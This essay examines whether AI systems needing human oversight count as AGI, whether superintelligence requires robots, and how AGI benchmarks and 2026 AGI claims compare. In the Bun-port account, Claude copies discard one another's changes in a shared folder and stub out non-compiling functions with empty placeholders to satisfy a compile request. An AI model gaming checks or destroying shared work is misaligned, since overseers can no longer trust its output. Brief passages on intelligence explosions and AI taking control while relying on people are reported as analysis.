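# Do AI systems that still need human help count as AGI, and does superintelligence need self-replicating robots?

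## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. Some researchers and companies already apply the term AGI to systems that match people at many tasks but still need people to direct them, check their work and step in when they fail. Others reject that use. They also disagree about whether better software alone could be enough to reach superintelligence, or whether progress might stall until robots can build chips, power plants and more robots.

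A programming job from May 2026 shows how both arguments start. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, and his team had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and they were tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such errors, but switching meant translating 535,496 lines of code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the job in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

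Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began interfering with one another because some ran commands that shelved or discarded changes in a folder they all shared. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, the copies replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, so he added a rule against that too. Once the whole test suite passed on all six platforms, he confirmed that the tests were running, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

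Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his figure of three engineers for a year is a guess by someone with an interest in the result. It is easier to check that the result exists, because the developer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a Bun release that had not yet come out in his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The port introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner says the team has fixed.

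Two people can accept every fact in this account and still disagree about whether the system is AGI. One may point to the year's worth of engineering done in 11 days, and the other to how often Sumner had to step in. If the job were AI research instead of Bun, copies of a model might improve the software that produces their successors, and the successors might do the same. The result might be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. How far this loop could run on existing chips depends on technology and economics, not on whether today's systems are called AGI.

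### Narrow AI and the two conditions in OpenAI's definition

The reference publisher EBSCO describes narrow AI as AI that outperforms people at specific, limited tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives the examples of Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; the Go program AlphaGo; and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. Being superhuman at one task has never been enough for a system to be called AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that Excel beats any person at complex financial equations.

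EBSCO also lists chatbots under narrow AI, a label that no longer fits them well. Fletcher and Khan, who are skeptical of AGI as a concept, grant that a single current system can perform plausibly in a wide range of contexts. This range doesn't show that "general" is the right label either.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives a widely quoted definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition requires both breadth, meaning that the system outperforms people at most of the work the economy values, and autonomy, meaning that it does so largely by itself. A system can meet either condition without the other. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but does only one job. A program that outperformed experts in most professions, but needed an engineer beside it to restart it, would have breadth but not autonomy.

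The Bun port cannot settle the dispute about breadth, since programming is only one kind of work. Its evidence on autonomy is difficult for both sides, because Claude wrote the code and did most of the reviewing, but the first full run would have failed without Sumner. The Charter does not specify how many interventions are too many for a system to count as "highly" autonomous.

Much depends on which definition a speaker has in mind, and several well-known ones don't require autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and by that definition Sumner's role would hardly matter. Fletcher and Khan quote Google's definition, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's, the point at which AI can match people at all tasks. They also quote OpenAI's Charter but leave out the word "highly" before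 "autonomous", a small slip that affects the condition in dispute. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term.

METR's *AGI*, a primer from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines AGI as AI that can take over the great bulk of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even when a project is complex and lasts for months. The definition doesn't use the word "autonomous", but automating a project of several months presumably leaves little room for an engineer who repairs the process every few days. METR also mentions definitions that measure economic effects instead of abilities, such as the threshold of $100 billion in profits reportedly set in an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. We could infer very little about a system's breadth or autonomy from those profits.

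### How physical work dropped out of AGI

METR's primer traces one early definition of AGI to the physicist Mark Gubrud, who was writing about war in 1997. He defined it as AI that rivals the human brain and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Read strictly, this definition requires the intelligence to run a factory, but not a body that can work in one. But Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, one of the earliest papers to use the term, also discusses self-replicating manufacturing. He warned that either self-replicating production or military production fully automated by AI would destabilize a confrontation between equal powers.

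According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a computer that could do any task a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then fell behind computing, and most of the field retreated to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those. (Science News dates the term itself to the mid-20th century but names no text from that time.)

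Some definitions of AGI still include physical work. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), David Scott Krueger, who heads the organization Evitable, describes AGI as AI "able to do anything a human can", which would include fixing cars. OpenAI's Charter is ambiguous. Science News interprets "economically valuable" work as work at a computer, but the Charter does not state that limit, and nursing and plumbing are also economically valuable. Whether AGI in the Charter's sense requires robots therefore depends on how much economically valuable work is physical and how literally one takes "most".

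Definitions of superintelligence focus more consistently on intellectual ability than definitions of AGI do. METR describes superintelligence as AI that is more capable than all skilled humans at intellectual tasks, which is also the top level on Google DeepMind's scale of AGI. METR separately lists robots that could automate virtually all physical tasks as something AGI might lead to. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, instead treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing. That usage obscures the difference between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them, and the dispute over software and robots is about how AI might get from one to the other.

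### What a human handler does

A human handler is a person whose work an AI system needs in order to finish a job. "Needs human help" covers at least five kinds of work, and the Bun port involved all of them.

- Setting goals. Sumner decided that Bun should move to Rust, that the move should happen all at once, and that the new code should closely resemble the old. This may be the most durable of the five. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* names deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people.
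- Building the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Claude Code supplied most of it here, and Sumner says that he would otherwise have had to write his own. Within it he set up loops in which one copy of Claude wrote code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the fixes.
- Rescue, when the system gets stuck or goes wrong. The discarded changes and the empty placeholders both belong here. Sumner's habit was to repair the process that produced bad code and let Claude redo the work, instead of correcting the code by hand.
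- Checking the output. Copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself with the old and new versions side by side.
- Physical upkeep. Not much of this is visible in the account. The rented server ran out of disk space and crashed several times, and Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on disk speed, so a single slow search could freeze the work for minutes. Behind that server stood the cloud company's technicians, a power grid and the factories that made the chips, none of which he had to think about.

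Machines had already taken over part of this work. Claude edited its own loops at Sumner's request and did most of the checking. Setting goals, building a harness, rescue and checking are all work with information, so better software could in principle reduce the human share of each. Replacing a failed disk is physical work that a person or machine has to do. Most people who argue about whether current systems are AGI are thinking of help with information. Physical upkeep matters mainly to those who ask whether AI systems could keep going if every human vanished.

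### Copying a model and reproducing its machinery

A finished AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill a terabyte, which a 400-gigabit-per-second network link would transfer in 20 seconds. The copy has every skill of the original from the start, whereas a second engineer would have to be hired and trained.

But the copy can't run without chips, and chips are scarce. Sumner estimates that the computing for the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $15,000 a day. Anyone who wanted a thousand such teams could copy the file at almost no cost but would need a thousand times as many chips.

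Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, set out the difference in January 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She argues that AI systems could at first multiply without new hardware. They could distill themselves into smaller models (train a small model to imitate a large one) or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects these gains to run out eventually. Further growth would then require mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, constructing buildings to hold the chips, and adding power stations to run them. People do much of that work now, and AI systems would need robots at every stage to do it alone.

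Copying a model also copies everything it has learned, but much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is in the heads of its staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that the systems will be able to work it out by experiment. "AI that can replicate itself" may refer to copying a file or to running an entire industry, so it helps to find out which one a speaker means.

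### Intellect and power over the physical world

METR and most others define superintelligence in terms of intellect, which leaves open how much such a system could change outside the computer. In their debate, Cotra and Lee consider a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do, though he guesses that it would take tens of millions of people and hopes that they would refuse. Such an AI would have great power over the physical world but would still depend on people for physical work. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while relying on people for key physical tasks.

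Intellect might also bring much less power than that. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* doubts that AGI would be a sudden shock to the economy, on the grounds that a technology has economic effects only when people adopt it, which takes decades. Altman worries instead about power held by a handful of companies that control superintelligence.

Many arguments about superintelligence fail to separate intellectual ability from physical capability. Someone predicts AI that outthinks every scientist, and someone else objects that it could not pour concrete or repair an electrical transformer. Both may be right. They disagree only if the prediction was about what the AI could do in the physical world, in which case the dispute is over how quickly intellectual ability leads to physical capability. Cotra and Lee disagree about this. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly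 because the AI controlling them is poor, in which case smarter AI would fix much of the problem. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, because robot hands lack a human sense of touch and the machines wear out or break down too soon to be worth the money.

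## How is general intelligence tested, and what do the tests say?

Even with physical work left out of AGI, anyone designing a test has to choose the mental tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and how to judge a machine that excels at most of the tasks but is hopeless at one. Researchers have made these choices so differently that the same system can count as AGI under one scheme and fall well short under another.

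### A grid of performance and breadth

Many later papers start from a scheme by Google DeepMind researchers in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The scheme rates AI systems on performance and breadth. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth is the range of tasks it does that well, and is rated as either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

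| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
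| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upward, the percentiles are based only on adults who have the skill being tested, so a rating for English writing excludes people who can't read or aren't fluent in English. This makes the standard higher than it looks. A Competent AGI must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. If those tasks include professional ones, probably no single person meets that standard, since a good tax lawyer is rarely also a competent translator and programmer.

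Morris and colleagues accept that a robot body would make a system more general, but they don't require one. They call some abilities to manage one's own thinking "key prerequisites" for generality, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. Asking for help at the right time therefore counts in a system's favor. They rate autonomy on a separate scale. They also rate what a system can do in principle, whether or not anyone has put it to work. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write good enough prompts.

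"Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models as of September 2023 as Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy. Their overall rating was Emerging AGI because it depends on performance at most tasks. The paper's September 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 examples, so it doesn't reassess the ratings for newer models.

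Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), applied the levels to models from early 2026 and concluded they were not yet AGI. He considered them experts at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days or learning from experience over more than about a week. These are his own estimates, not test results, and such judgments go out of date quickly. Only a few months later, the Bun port ran for 11 days, though Sumner was there to repair the process.

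No official test exists, because Morris and colleagues chose not to propose one. They also hesitate to fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, since people aren't good at everything either. Yet they write that a system passing "the majority" of a benchmark could be assumed to have reached the level being tested, and that finding tasks which people can typically do and a system can't is enough to rule the system out. These standards can conflict. A system that handles 95% of the tasks but can't remember anything from last week passes under the majority standard, but fails under the other if a few ordinary counterexamples are enough.

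According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that generality comes in degrees and object to the grid's two settings for breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These levels would suit a chatbot that can do most office work but nothing with images, which fits neither column of the grid very well.

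### Ten abilities at ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) provide a numerical measure, which the grid lacks. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its proficiency at each. Their standard is one such person, not the pooled expertise of every profession, so in this respect it is lower than Morris and colleagues' standard.

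They chose the tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly. They assumed that the tests in such a group draw on a shared ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

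Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The total is its AGI Score, and 100% means AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. A grader gives the system tasks adapted from tests for people. The task for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, losing 2 points for induction and the single point for adaptation.

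| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

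Just over half of GPT-5's points came from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It did worst at storing long-term memories. A grader might test this by asking it to recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day, or to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Speed was the next weakest area, because both models read, write and calculate quickly but were slow at tests with images and sound, or could not do them. Both also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts.

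The zero for memory depends on what the grader counts as memory. Users often make up for the missing memory by pasting notes or a whole codebase into the model's context window, the text it can work with at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are costly and stop working once a task has accumulated days or weeks of material. Todd expects that GPT-5.4 in a suitable harness would score higher, especially for memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability, or that 100% would be enough for AGI. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a year-old score for one model and shouldn't be taken to show what current systems can do.

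Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice too. Doubling the weight on memory storage and shrinking the others to compensate would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51%. Morris and colleagues had already raised a more basic doubt, warning that many tests designed for people may not measure the same things in machines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind levels with its own list of mental abilities. It argues that existing efforts leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

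### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 900/10 = 90%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. A system that scores 90% in every domain would get 90% by either method, so the arithmetic mean is the same for an all-round system and one that fails a domain completely.

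Hendrycks and colleagues are aware of this problem. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with a score that adds the parts up. The problem affects how close to AGI a system seems, but not their verdict on whether it is AGI, because they require 100% and a system can't reach that with anything missing.

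*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates their scores using other types of average. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% in that paper, one point above the current table, while the geometric mean is close to zero for both models. But the geometric mean also has a defect, because it rewards a tiny gain in a missing domain too much. If the nine-domain system's memory score rose from 0% to 1%, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 63%.

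The paper's preferred measure softens the effect by averaging over a family of means. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, the mean with setting p is ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p). This is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, when p is −1. Averaging over every p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, and would give the nine-domain system about 36%. The paper supports the 24% by citing GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test made of puzzles. This is weak support because two percentages from different scales can be close without measuring the same thing.

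*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result within each family of abilities instead of an average, and sets a minimum for every family at each level. A system therefore cannot make up for failing at memory by excelling at mathematics.

Under a strict rule such as the geometric mean, someone born deaf might score 0 overall because they score 0 for auditory processing, but nobody would doubt their general intelligence. Lacking memory seems worse than lacking hearing because so many other tasks depend on memory, and none of these averages measures that dependence.

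Averages can also hide differences within a single ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, describe two systems with the same mean score, one of which fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how concentrated a system's successes are among the easier tasks. This would help a human handler decide how closely to supervise a system. If it fails only at hard tasks, the handler knows roughly when to step in, but a system that fails at trivial tasks needs watching all the time.

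### Skill that training data can buy

All these scores describe what a system can do when tested. François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such scores measure skill rather than intelligence, however they are averaged. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, he writes, a developer can give a system any level of skill at a given task.

Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, using an ability that would also have worked for many other things. We can therefore infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, but not from a program's, because its programmers may have done the learning and put the result into the code. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

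Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The definition takes into account the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has met before, how much knowledge it started with and how much practice it needed. Suppose two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after ten thousand. A test of skill would rank them equal, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, provided both started with the same knowledge.

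To test this, Chollet created ARC, a set of puzzles that require only the basic knowledge people are thought to have from birth. ARC Prize says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the latest version, which is built from games, isolates abstract reasoning.

Chollet grants that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want a particular task done. Someone who needs tax returns filed doesn't need to care how the software learned to file them. But skill is a poor guide when a system has to handle, without more human help, situations its makers didn't foresee. In the Bun port, Claude was skilled at writing Rust, but when its copies began to discard one another's work, Sumner had to have the instructions changed. The distinction would hardly matter to an employer if developers could give a system skill at every task in advance, but it matters as long as new tasks keep turning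 up.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet it easily, while Chollet's may be so narrow that its test measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. It adds that his definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals.

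Dhar and colleagues compare models' results on ARC with their results on LMArena, which reflects human preferences, and find that the model that does better on one does not always do better on the other. They take this as evidence against intelligence tests in general, but it is fairly weak evidence against Chollet's view, because he never claimed that fast learners would give the answers people like best.

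### Do the abilities rise together?

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a single general factor, g, rather than just a wide range of abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed g to explain why. One such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. He collected results for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of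 the variation in these scores.

By that measure AI models look much more "general" than people, but the figure is inflated because newer models do better at everything, just as older children would if a whole school took the same tests. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell to 77%. Among models released close together, he found a share of 92% for those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for those from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop between the two periods to developers specializing in different things, such as code or long chains of reasoning, after a period when they all mainly built bigger models.

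Each of those two groups contained only seven models. The paper also reports a more dramatic fall, to 64% on four benchmarks, based on four models. Krakauer says four models are too few to confirm that a second factor has appeared. Even 77% is well above the usual range for people, so "fall" is a strong word for this change.

Krakauer also argues that models now improve at some skills at the expense of others. After he subtracts the general factor from the scores, the remainders mostly correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. Much of this follows from the subtraction itself. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one on another. If the remainders were similar in size, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if no skill came at the expense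 of another. The individual pairs are more informative. For example, competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

A general factor, however strong, describes a group of models and doesn't show whether any one of them has reached human level. If every model scored zero for long-term memory, memory would add no variation to the data, and the analysis wouldn't reveal the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most serious.

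Krakauer and Hendrycks also disagree about whether to test a model with its tools. Krakauer says that testing a model without them is like testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool as a crutch that hides poor memory. The answer may depend partly on who operates the tool. If a harness saves and retrieves notes on its own, the whole system can remember things for the purposes of its work. But if a person has to choose the notes and paste them in, that person supplies some of the memory.

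### A system at human level on some tasks only

A system that matches a well-educated adult in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but can do nothing else, would get 30% from Hendrycks and colleagues. On the DeepMind grid it would probably count as narrow, and its level would depend on how well it performed compared with skilled adults. Chollet would want to know how it had acquired those skills and how quickly it could learn something new, since no amount of existing skill makes up for an inability to learn. Krakauer's method gives no result for a single system.

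The schemes disagree more about a system that can do nearly everything. Suppose it lacks only long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it 90% and say it isn't AGI, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* would fail it at any level that demands some memory. Morris and colleagues require a system to do only most tasks, so its other strengths could make up for the gap and it could well qualify as Competent AGI. That depends on whether it must be able to learn new skills. They call this a prerequisite in one place but elsewhere leave open whether any task must always be included, so their paper could support either verdict.

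## Are the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived sound?

Several people claimed in 2026 that AGI already existed. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most carefully argued case in February, writing in *Nature* that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. In September, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era."

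### Judging machines the way we judge people

Chen and his colleagues work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. In practice, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either. They also don't require a system to think like a person or outperform people.

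We can't see into other people's minds, so we judge their understanding by what they say and do. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, using evidence at three levels of difficulty. The lowest level is ordinary literacy and conversation, according to Erika Johnson's description of the article for the University of California. This is roughly what Alan Turing proposed to test in 1950, when he asked whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In a 2025 test of this kind, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans correctly. The expert level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the expert level, and they see no reason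 to require more of a machine when so few people could meet the superhuman standard.

They also reply to the standard objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, and the comments below it quote several of these replies:

- Language models make things up. People also have false memories, and often assert them confidently.
- Models don't act unless someone prompts them. An oracle that spoke only when questioned, but always answered accurately, would still be intelligent.
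- They have no body. We would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did nothing to reduce his intelligence.
- They need far more data than a child. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

The reply about bodies is good, because the objection would exclude some people too. But Daniel Story, in the comments, finds the reply hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' initial definition. If general intelligence means doing almost everything a human mind can do, that may include controlling a body, and the alien on the radio might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Chen and colleagues could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as most recent definitions of AGI do.

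The chess comparison is weaker because it shows only that the two players are equally skilled, which nobody had denied. By Chollet's definition, the player who needed only a year to reach that level is more intelligent. The reply about made-up facts also doesn't address part of the complaint. Another commenter notes that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly which of their answers to distrust, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict.

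The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the whole method. He imagines an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test without having any intelligence, so it matters how a system arrives at its answers. When a person answers well, we already know that a human brain produced the answers. We don't know that about a machine, and Maudlin thinks we should take this difference into account. He is right that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. But he also assumes that language models produce good output without intelligence, which is the point in dispute. A fairer test would be to give them problems whose answers nobody could have stored.

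*Turing cycles* (2026) raises a different objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI. The difference matters because some definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's Charter, require autonomy as well as intelligence. The oracle would be generally intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standards but would not meet the Charter's definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues make a reasonable case that models have broad, expert-level ability when someone puts a question to them, but they don't try to show that models could do most of the economy's work by themselves.

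### What OpenAI and Nvidia said about Astra

Brockman was careful at the launch on September 3. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Under a clause in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, declaring AGI could have had legal consequences, so both companies had a reason to care what the word meant. Now OpenAI can use the word freely, and Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term.

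Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI either. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term."

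Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." Fortune (2026) reports that he credited a training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting an earlier post in which he put the number at 300,000. The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly did, as is clear from the title of The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already declared AGI once that year, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition and no evidence, so his post adds only his opinion to the case.

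### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that ARC Prize built to test Chollet's idea of intelligence. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and offers a few moves, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, without being told either, over several increasingly difficult levels. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of the world helps little.

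*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, describes how Google's Gemini 3 model used the ARC color code while solving a puzzle from an earlier version, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, which gave ARC Prize a reason to make the new games unfamiliar. The games used for official scores are private and deliberately different from the public ones. This partly answers Maudlin, since a table can't contain replies to games its makers have never seen.

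The score depends on how many moves a system needs. If the median tester who finished a level took *h* moves and the system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped slightly above 100%. A system that takes 20 moves where the median tester took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first three can score at most 40%.

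ARC Prize ran Astra on the games with two different harnesses, and the results were far apart.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes it writes to itself, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI complained that its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh at every turn. The official harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI's own version kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider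 Adapter, does the same for Astra.

The memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, including "none." With the Standard harness, it reached 62.7% only at the maximum setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a huge improvement over Sol's 7.8% in one generation.

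The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. Unlike some other harnesses, it also contains no advice about the games. The paper describes a harness built at Duke University by researchers who had studied some of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, much of the intelligence came from the people who designed the harness. Nobody gave Astra a strategy in that way, though ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

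ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete that level. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. That estimate appeared alongside results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and OpenAI has an interest in a low figure. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra scores higher with either harness than a typical person does.

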